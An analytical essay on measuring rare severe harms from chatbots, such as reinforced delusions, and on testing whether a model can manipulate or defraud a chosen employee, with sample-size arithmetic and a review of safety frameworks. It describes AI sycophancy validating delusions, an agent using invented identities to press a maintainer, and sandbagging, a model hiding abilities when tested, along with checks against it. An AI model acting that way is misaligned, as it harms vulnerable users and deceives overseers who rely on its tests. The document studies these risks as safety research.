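Even rare severe effects can harm many people if a chatbot has enough users. If a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users and one in 10,000 suffers a severe effect, 120,000 people are harmed.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of serious trouble in a given week. The last column of this table applies these estimates to the 900 million weekly users that Digital Trends reported a year later.

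| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people, if the share is unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania (a state of extreme energy and elation or irritability) | 0.07% | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.35 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.35 million |

The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. The last column is only a rough guide, because OpenAI has since replaced the models in use, and the 2026 report on its progress contains a new user count but no new shares.

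OpenAI detected these signs by applying detailed written definitions, checked by clinicians, to conversations. It warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The main difficulty is that when a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases even if the false alarm rate is low.

For example, a reported share of 0.07% could arise if only 0.03% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the system caught 80% of them but wrongly flagged one in 2,200 other users. About two thirds of the flagged users would then be false alarms. The same 0.07% could also arise if the true share were 0.14% and the system missed half of those users but raised no false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases, but it did not publish either error rate with the estimates.

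OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. But they were judging whether the chatbot's replies were acceptable, so this doesn't measure how reliably anyone can identify a user in trouble. A case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, also points out that OpenAI's analysis was automated and not peer-reviewed.

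### Whether chatbots cause the delusions

All these figures count signs that people show while using a chatbot, whether or not the chatbot caused them. People also become psychotic without chatbots, so some of the 630,000 would have been just as ill anyway. Others may be worse off because of the chatbot, and some may be better off because it calmed them down or persuaded them to see a doctor.

In the sceptical paper *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technology into their delusions. Hamilton Morrin, a researcher at King's College London, and his colleagues found that users typically believed they had received a revelation about reality, thought that the AI was sentient or divine, or formed a romantic or other attachment to it. Morrin considers these modern versions of long-standing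 types of delusion, according to Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. A person who would otherwise have believed that the television was sending her messages might now believe that ChatGPT is doing so.

Illness can also lead people to chatbots. The scoping review notes that people in the early stages of a first psychotic episode often search online for explanations of their strange experiences, and chatbots can now take the place of search engines. We should therefore expect some of a chatbot's users to have psychosis even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone.

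But a chatbot, unlike a television, answers the user. *Delusions by design?* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes reports in which conversations with chatbots appear to amplify psychotic thinking, for example by validating a user's belief that someone is persecuting her. Carlbring and Andersson themselves accept that chatbots may reinforce such thinking through sycophancy.

*Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin et al., 2026) offers an explanation of how this could work. It treats a chatbot's replies as testimony, like the word of another person, and argues that features such as the chatbot's memory and its manner towards the user affect how much weight she gives them. It also suggests that some brain states, including those involving dopamine, may make people more susceptible to such testimony.

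A simple calculation shows how much the weight a user gives to a chatbot's agreement could matter. Suppose two users each think there is a 10% chance that their neighbours are spying on them, and a chatbot agrees with each of them ten times. One user treats every agreement as weak evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.05, and she ends up at about 15%. The other treats every agreement as new and fairly strong evidence that multiplies the odds by 1.5, and she ends up at about 86%. The second user mistakenly counts ten agreements as ten separate pieces of evidence, when the chatbot was only repeating her own suspicion.

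On this account, delusions are the extreme end of a spectrum, and many more users report changes in conviction or "revelatory" experiences that affect how they live without amounting to psychosis. If so, counts of people with clinical symptoms leave out most of the people affected. But this is a theoretical argument, with no estimate of how many there are.

There is little direct clinical evidence. The scoping review found only seven articles; six were conceptual, and the seventh was the test with simulated users. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) collected 35 reported cases in which psychotic symptoms began or got worse around the time someone was using a chatbot. Cases like these can show that something deserves study, but they exclude people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. *Psychosis in the Age of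 Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) accordingly treats "AI-induced psychosis" as a working idea rather than an established diagnosis.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking to model how influence between user and chatbot builds up and fades over a conversation. This can help explain how a delusion grows once it has begun, but it can't show how often chatbots start one, because everyone in the data had delusional thoughts.

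The most useful data so far come from a review of health records at one large medical centre. The review, reported in Dolan (2026), *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients, and 61% of these cases were people having their first psychotic episode. This may mean that people are most vulnerable when a delusion is still forming, but that inference depends on whether first episodes were less common among the centre's other patients with psychosis. First-episode patients may also be younger and use chatbots more.

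Several of the clinical papers propose that harm requires both a vulnerable person and a certain kind of chatbot. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. The scoping review adds that because a chatbot is available all night, heavy users may sleep less and spend less time with other people, and both are risk factors for psychosis.

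If that is right, the two sides of the dispute are closer than they appear. Even if nearly everyone harmed was already vulnerable, the chatbot could still be a cause, because some of them might have stayed well without it. But the same chatbot would have little or no such effect on most people.

Chatbots have probably made some people's delusions worse, since the logs contain replies that plainly encourage them. The number of people affected is unknown. Digital Trends reports that the *Wall Street Journal* has linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in a single year, but these links don't establish that the conversations caused any of them. OpenAI's model updates could have provided better evidence. The company estimated in 2025 that undesired replies in sensitive conversations had fallen by 65% to 80%, but it didn't estimate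 whether fewer users showed signs of psychosis afterwards.

### When the average shows a benefit

A system can harm a few people severely while making the average person better off. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss the evidence with GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. The chatbot's ability to answer a person's particular reasons could also strengthen a false belief if it argued for that belief.

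Suppose a chatbot lowers belief in some falsehood by 2 points for 9,999 users in 10,000 and raises it by 60 points for the remaining one. The average effect is a reduction of 1.994 points, compared with 2 points if the harmed user were left out, and no realistic experiment could detect the difference. Among 1.2 billion users, 120,000 people would become far more convinced of something false, while the headline result would still be that the chatbot makes people's beliefs more accurate.

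An experiment with 2,190 participants would have only a 20% chance of including one such person. The large UK study, with over 42,000 participants, would include about four, and comparing the spread of ratings between groups would not reveal them. The experiment probably wouldn't have harmed these people anyway, because a nine-minute conversation about a political issue is very different from weeks of conversation about a dead brother.

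The average time people spend with a chatbot also doesn't show how many of them use it heavily. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers talk with it for over three hours at a stretch. From the average alone, as many as 8% could be spending three hours a day on it, if the others hardly used it. Readers know the group is smaller only because OpenAI also published the 2% figure.

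A rare effect is easier to find by studying only vulnerable people. Suppose one user in 300 is severely vulnerable, roughly the share of conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, and only these users are harmed. A harm rate of one in 10,000 among all users is then one in 33 among the vulnerable. A study of a few hundred vulnerable people could detect that rate, although deliberately exposing them to the risk would be unethical. Still, 32 of every 33 would not be harmed, so vulnerability, like the traits in the persuasion studies, would be a poor predictor of whether a particular person is harmed.

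## Testing the claim that a model cannot move a chosen person

A model that harms one user in 10,000 can look harmless in a test with thousands of participants, and so can a model that deceives only one kind of employee. A developer who claims that a model can't move a chosen person therefore has to show that the test would have revealed the ability if the model had it. Besides the test result itself, this takes four premises:

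1. The participants resemble the people an adversary would choose.
2. The outcome that the researchers measured resembles the dangerous act.
3. The model had the time, identity, information and repeated attempts that an adversary would give it.
4. The test was large enough to exclude a rare large effect.

If all four conditions hold and the model moved nobody, the developer can conclude that it would rarely move a chosen person, and can estimate how rarely.

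The test doesn't have to resemble the attack closely, as long as every difference makes the test easier for the model. A model that can't talk anybody into a harmless act after a month of trying, with every advantage, is unlikely to talk an officer into a harmful one in an afternoon. Survey experiments don't meet this condition, because some of their features help the model and others hinder it.

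### Participants, outcomes and resources

The persuasion experiments recruited volunteers, mostly through paid-survey websites, and none reported separate results for officials or trained staff. A developer could argue that volunteers are easier to persuade than professionals, so a model that fails to persuade volunteers will also fail to persuade a finance officer. This may be right for arguments about policy, but it is doubtful for requests to pay an invoice, which the officer receives every day.

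Results don't even carry over from one group of volunteers to another. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, results in finance, public policy and health poorly predicted one another. The researchers advise testing a model in the high-risk fields and the countries where people will use it.

The measured effect also depends on the outcome chosen. In the public policy studies, people who talked with the model were significantly more likely than those who read cards to agree to sign a petition, but not to give money. In finance, they were significantly more likely to stake money, but not to ask for a meeting with a financial adviser. In health, neither kind of act became significantly more common. A small effect on one act is therefore weak evidence about the effect on another, even when the same people face both choices within a few minutes. None of these acts depended on a lie about who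 was asking, whereas paying a forged invoice does.

The model was also limited to one text conversation with each participant. Akbulut and colleagues point out that they didn't assess people using a model to write manipulative material for other kinds of campaign, or influence through audio and video. Their results therefore don't cover the fraudster's letter or a phone call that imitates the chief executive's voice.

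Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that other actors may put significantly more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing the risk, so the company's tests have to be conservative. A conservative test of influence would give the model at least a false identity, facts about the target, weeks instead of minutes, and permission to try again after a refusal. These resources are not hard to get. The agent that pressed an open-source maintainer for approval in July 2026 was refused, but it did its own research and invented its own identities.

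### How many people it takes to exclude a rare effect

Suppose a model writes to n officers and none of them approves the forged invoice. If each officer had a probability p of approving, the chance of seeing no approvals would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

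p ≈ 3/n

If none of 300 officers approves, the true approval rate could still be as high as 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 officers with no approvals, or about 4,700 with one.

The rule assumes that the testers drew people at random from the population the adversary would choose from, so a test on 3,000 survey volunteers gives a limit only for survey volunteers. The sample size is also the number of people, not the number of messages. Suppose 300 officers each receive ten forged invoices and approve none. If every officer ran the same risk each time, the 3,000 messages would show that the risk is at most 0.1% per message. But if a fixed few always approve forged invoices, the test only shows that they make up less than 1% of officers.

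People who never saw the message don't count toward the sample size either. If only 60% of 3,000 officers open the message and nobody approves, the upper limit on the approval rate among those who opened it is 3/1,800, or 1 in 600.

Sometimes the whole population is smaller than the required sample. If a company has 1,000 employees and exactly one would fall for the model, testers have to approach 950 of them to have a 95% chance of including that person.

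Akbulut and colleagues divided 10,101 participants among nine studies and three conditions, or about 374 people per combination. Even for an act that nobody performs unprompted, finding no cases among 374 people would leave an upper limit of 0.8% on its rate. If results don't carry over between subjects and countries, each combination needs its own 3,000 people. Testing one version of the model's instructions in all nine studies would then take 27,000 people, nearly three times as many as the whole project had.

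The calculation so far works for forged invoices, because nobody approves one without being asked. Donations and changes of opinion also happen without the persuader, so researchers have to compare two shares, each with its own chance error. Suppose that the same share r of people act in both groups, with n people in each. The 95% upper limit on the model's effect is then about:

1.645 × √(2r(1 − r)/n)

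Setting this to 0.001 gives the number of people needed to exclude an effect on 1 person in 1,000:

| Share who act without the persuader | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 (and no comparison group) |
| 0.1% | 5,400 |
| 1% | 54,000 |
| 10% | 490,000 |

These sample sizes are optimistic because they assume that the two groups come out exactly equal. If the model has no effect, the exposed group will come out ahead by chance about half the time, and the test will then fail to exclude an effect of 1 in 1,000. For an 80% chance of excluding it, the test needs about 2.3 times as many people.

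Noise in ratings causes the same problem. If one person in a hundred moves 60 points because she misread the scale, the comparison group will contain false large effects, and researchers will need the 54,000 people in the table to find or rule out rare real ones. They can reduce the noise by asking anybody who moves that far to confirm her answer, or by asking again the next day. Better still, they can measure an act that nobody performs by accident.

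### Failing the tests, or lacking the skills

Dassanayake and colleagues set out what would be needed to argue that a model is unable to manipulate the staff of the AI company that built it. They describe a direct version of this inability argument, based on tests of manipulation, and an indirect version, based on the skills that manipulation requires.

For the direct version, they suggest controlled studies that expose people to manipulation by a model and, for comparison, by humans, across many realistic settings and many kinds of people. Their example of an acceptable result is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, that takes about 4,600 people per task if there are no successes, or about 6,600 if there is one. Ten tasks would need about 46,000 people, or fewer if each person faced the model several times,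 which would probably make them warier.

The model also has to perform at its best. Developers train their models not to manipulate, so a low score may reflect that training rather than a lack of ability. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, training the model further to manipulate, or searching for prompts that get around its refusals.

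A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is an awkward problem here, because deceiving the testers about its abilities would itself be manipulation. The paper lists three checks:

- Testers can vary the setting and the signs of monitoring, and look for sudden improvements.
- They can add random noise to the model's internal parameters. A model that lacks the ability should get steadily worse, while one that was hiding it may improve at first.
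- They can put the model in situations where it must either keep underperforming at a real cost or reveal what it can do.

Dassanayake and colleagues warn that these checks can't yet give complete assurance.

The indirect version is meant to show that the model lacks a skill that an attack needs to succeed. The paper lists three such skills. Situational awareness is the model's understanding of its own circumstances, such as which employees have which privileges. Strategic planning is the ability to form a plan and adapt it after setbacks. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want, and how they will react.

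The researchers consider this version weaker because it assumes that the list covers every way an attack could work. Strength in one skill can also make up for weakness in another. For example, they say a model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate somebody in a short exchange. A forged invoice is one such exchange, and it needs less planning than a month-long campaign.

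In July 2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought the systems of the time probably couldn't carry out advanced manipulation attacks, so they considered inability arguments available. They also noted that nobody had yet tested a model manipulating people to disable oversight or obtain sensitive data.

That view quickly became outdated, at least for the indirect version. The agent that failed to win over the maintainer showed at least some strategic planning. In the summary of its October 2026 safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it can't rule out that its newest model, without safeguards, is approaching a threshold for stealth and situational awareness. According to the same commentary, the model is much better than earlier models at recognising tests, though it is unclear how much this affects the results.

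None of this shows that the model could manipulate a chosen employee. But a developer can no longer easily argue that such a model lacks situational awareness, and has more reason to check whether a poor score reflects the model's real ability. The developer then has to rely on direct tests, which are more expensive.

### Where developers and lawmakers draw the line

A developer has to rule out different things depending on whose threshold applies, because some thresholds concern large numbers of people and others a particular person.

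| Rule | What it concerns | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's manipulation level | Mainly scale | Average effects, reach, and tests on people whose decisions could cause severe harm |
| OpenAI's framework until April 2025 | Individuals, at its top level | The share of people a model can get to act against their interests |
| EU Code of Practice | Both | Average effects for populations, tests with chosen targets for decision-makers |
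| Article 5 of the EU's AI Act | Individuals and groups | What a system did, or would probably do, to the people concerned |

The latest wording of Google's level covers changes a model brings about "over the course of interactions with the model" and that are likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

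A model could in principle reach this level by influencing one person, if that person controlled something important enough. But the company recommends only moderate security for such a model, because it expects the harm to come relatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself against large-scale misuse. This reasoning fits a propaganda campaign better than a single payment that leaves the account the same afternoon. The wording about interactions also fits a chatbot better than a letter that a model drafts and a person sends.

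The current version of the framework adds a lower "tracked" level for chemical and biological weapons, covering harm that is significant but not severe. It has no lower level for manipulation, so a model that could reliably defraud a single company might stay below both the manipulation threshold and the cyber threshold, which concerns high-impact attacks.

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind counts economic, physical and psychological harm to individuals among the outcomes of manipulation, alongside harm to groups and to society. But the threshold depends on the total amount of harm.

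Under the framework, a model that reaches none of the critical levels poses an acceptable risk because it should lack the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The framework requires a safety case only once a model reaches a critical level, so a developer following it never has to set out the premises of this inability argument for a model that seems to fall short.

According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), when Google introduced its manipulation level, a company representative described a new set of evaluations with human participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about 14 pages on harmful manipulation, including threat models and testing by outsiders. The summary that thezvi quotes lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and stealth as the areas where the company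 can't rule out that the model is approaching a threshold. Manipulation isn't on that list, and the report's chapter on safeguards against misuse covers only cyberattacks and weapons, so Google has presumably concluded that the model falls short of the manipulation level.

OpenAI, by contrast, no longer tracks persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. The first version, published in December 2023, included persuasion. Its highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest, which is close to the finance officer's case. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, it said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. These measures may stop some harm, but the framework no longer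 requires OpenAI to show that a model falls below a persuasion threshold.

A developer who signs the EU's Code of Practice can't settle the part about high-stakes decision-makers with an average from a survey.

Article 5 of the AI Act deals most directly with individuals. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of a person or group, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that harmfully exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. A decision that somebody would not otherwise have taken is an individual effect of +1. But the article bans practices rather than capabilities, so a general-purpose model doesn't break it merely by being able to deceive an officer, and developers get no capability threshold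 to test against.

### Tests with chosen targets

In a better test, researchers would list specific people, and the act the model should get from each, before the model began. They would then report how many people on the list did the act chosen for them. If the model could instead choose its targets from thousands of people, or drop anyone who seemed doubtful, as scam operations do, its success rate would measure its influence over the easiest targets.

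A test like this can refute a claim of inability with far fewer people than it would need to support one. If 1 in 200 officers would fall for the model, a test on 300 has a 78% chance of finding at least one. If none does, the developer can claim only that the rate is below 1%.

The participants should do the job in question. Researchers could pay accounts staff to work through a morning's invoices in a copy of a payment system, with a few model-written forgeries among many genuine requests. A bonus for paying genuine suppliers on time and a penalty for paying forged invoices would recreate some of the job's pressure. The forgeries should be rare because people in an exercise will look for the trick.

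When the outcome is a rating, researchers should report both the average and the share of each group that moved by more than 20, 40 and 60 points.

An employer could run an even more realistic test with consenting staff. Employees would agree that somebody might try to trick them into approving a payment or sharing a password within the next six months. The model would have several weeks, a false identity, an artificial voice and whatever information an outsider could find. The payment system would block any fraudulent payment before money moved, and the researchers would explain the deception immediately afterwards.

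Human testers should try to deceive a similar group for comparison, since Google's threshold concerns additional harm. The report should also give the cost of each attempt. If a model succeeds as often as a human fraudster at a hundredth of the cost, a fraudster using the model can make a hundred times as many attempts for the same money.

More funding won't remove some limits of these exercises. Asking for consent warns the target, and staff who volunteer may be more careful than those who decline. An employee whose manager asks her to take part may not feel free to refuse, so the employer shouldn't learn who failed. The supplier or colleague whom the model impersonates should also consent. Some companies will still find the exercises too disruptive, like the one that cancelled its imitation of a request from the chief executive.

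Researchers can't ethically test some methods of influence. They can't threaten an officer's family, exploit her debts or make her fall in love, and they can't deliberately push a user who is losing touch with reality. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues used only small, staged harms, and afterwards explained the deception with a video, a text and a compulsory quiz. A developer can test honest arguments, impersonation and false urgency on consenting adults, but shouldn't use those tests to claim that a model can't influence someone through blackmail.

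### Simulated targets

Testers could avoid many of these problems by having another AI model play the target. Simulated officers don't get tired or require consent, and testers can run 3,000 of them overnight. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model tries to talk another into handing over money.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried the same task on people. They recruited American adults through Prolific in December 2025 and analyzed 274 of them. Half first watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI, and the other half did a tutorial that had them play a language model in training. Each person then met one of three AI persuaders. One asked for a charitable donation, one asked for money by any means and for no particular cause, and one recommended a hotel.

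Among people who had watched the video, 32.4% agreed to pay the persuader that had no cause. OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% for GPT-4o against a simulated target. Fan and colleagues conclude that tests between two AI models may overestimate how susceptible people are, perhaps because people judge the persuader's motives and credibility.

This warning is useful, but the evidence for it is limited. The six groups averaged about 46 people, so the confidence interval around 32.4% runs from roughly 20% to 48%. Participants knew that no money would change hands, which makes it easy to say yes. But the video had lowered their average trust in AI from 4.91 to 4.54 on a seven-point scale, which may have made them more cautious. The persuaders also differed, since Fan and colleagues' version adapted its messages to each person's demographic details.

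If simulated targets do give in more easily than people, they can help show that a model is unable to persuade a chosen person. A model that can't move even the simulated officers would probably fail with real ones. If it succeeded, that would be a reason to test it with people, since it might still fail with them. But this reasoning holds only if simulated targets give in more easily on every task. A simulated officer might remember the rule about calling the supplier every time, while a real one forgets it on a busy Friday, and then the simulation would understate the danger.

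The model under test may also behave differently with artificial participants than with real ones. Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations to add to their real ones, and the persuader used manipulative cues more often in these, probably because the artificial participants didn't respond as real ones did.

Susceptibility can also change quickly. Across the three tasks, Fan and colleagues' fifteen-minute tutorial cut participants' odds of doing what the AI steered them toward by 42%, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.045). If so little preparation can matter that much, a developer can't assume that results from untrained volunteers apply to trained staff, or that results from last year's staff apply to this year's.

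### Whether any finite test could be enough

No test proves that a model can't do something, because the next accounts officer may approve a forged payment after 3,000 have refused. The same is true of any safety claim that rests on testing, including claims about cars and medicines. A developer can still state a limit and the conditions under which it holds. For example, it could claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accounts staff at large companies will approve a forged payment within ten attempts over a month, when the model can use email and voice.

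Somebody still has to decide whether the limit is low enough. The limit is reassuring if an attacker targets one officer and didn't choose that officer for being gullible. But if criminals could use the model against 100,000 officers, the same limit would allow up to 100 successes.

The objection is stronger when the test doesn't resemble the attack. Adding participants reduces chance error, but a million survey volunteers can't show what an accountant does when a familiar supplier asks for payment, and no formula gives the size of the error this mismatch causes. People also find better ways to use a model after its release, so Dassanayake and colleagues want cautious thresholds, with a margin for new tools and further training.

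If a developer can't establish the four premises with reasonable effort, it should not claim that the model cannot move a chosen person. Its case for safety must then rely on safeguards that would work even if the model could deceive the officer, such as requiring two people to approve every large payment.

### Whether missing victims count as evidence

Tadepalli argues that powerful AI persuasion should have left visible traces by now. The argument also applies to fraud. If models could deceive chosen employees, criminals would be using them, and there would be victims. This inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many attempts criminals have made and how often the public would hear of a success.

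Suppose criminals have made N attempts on different people, and the public learns of a fraction d of the successes. If nobody has heard of any, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the success rate of about:

3/(N × d)

If there are 10,000 attempts and one success in ten becomes known, the upper limit on the success rate is 0.3%, which would be stronger evidence than any experiment so far has provided. If only one in a thousand becomes known, the limit is 30%, which excludes very little.

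For mass influence, d is probably high, because pollsters and researchers follow public opinion closely and would be likely to notice a shift of several points. The lack of evidence for such shifts therefore counts heavily against claims that AI systems are already changing the opinions of whole countries. For a chosen person, N is unknown and d could be very low. For example, a defrauded company may keep quiet, or may not know that an AI system wrote the message.

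The alleged $129 million fraud with AI imitations of executives, if it took place, is an example of AI helping to influence chosen people, though ordinary forgeries might have worked as well.

A sceptic could look instead at total losses from invoice fraud, which banks and insurers have reasons to count. If AI had made officers much easier to deceive, and many criminals were using it, losses should rise sharply. A flat trend would be good evidence that few criminals succeed this way, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do to one officer, because criminals might already make enough money from older methods.

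### Why the same average can be too high and too low

A laboratory average can exaggerate a model's influence over a population and understate its influence over a chosen person. For a population, the calculation is roughly:

lasting change = laboratory effect × share of people who have such a conversation × share of the effect that lasts

AI models moved people by 13.9 points in the comparison with debaters, and about 15% of the effect remained after some months. If a campaign got 5% of voters to have a similar conversation, the average voter would end up about 0.1 points closer to the campaign's position (13.9 × 0.05 × 0.15). The 5% is invented, but the laboratory effect is far larger than the lasting change in the population for any plausible figure.

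The officer's chance of approving the payment depends on whether the request seems to come from a real supplier and on how often the fraudster can try. It doesn't depend on what share of people have the conversation or how long the effect lasts. A persuader without a false identity has almost no chance of getting her approval, so a test that doesn't allow false identities will produce a result close to zero.

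| Feature of the experiments | As a guide to mass influence | As a guide to influence over the officer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants get paid to read to the end | Too high | Little error, because reading requests is her job |
| Researchers measure the effect at once | Too high, if opinions have to last until an election | Little error, because the payment leaves at once |
| The persuader doesn't pose as somebody the person trusts | Little error for open campaigns | Too low |
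| The persuader gets one conversation | Little error, because few voters would sit through several | Too low |
| Participants have little at stake and little chance to check claims | Too high | Too high |

The last row supports the sceptics' best point about chosen people. An officer who can call the supplier, and whose company requires a second signature, is better protected than a survey volunteer. Even a generous laboratory test may overstate the danger to her if the company enforces those rules, but a test in which the model couldn't impersonate a supplier will understate it if she can approve a payment based on one convincing email.
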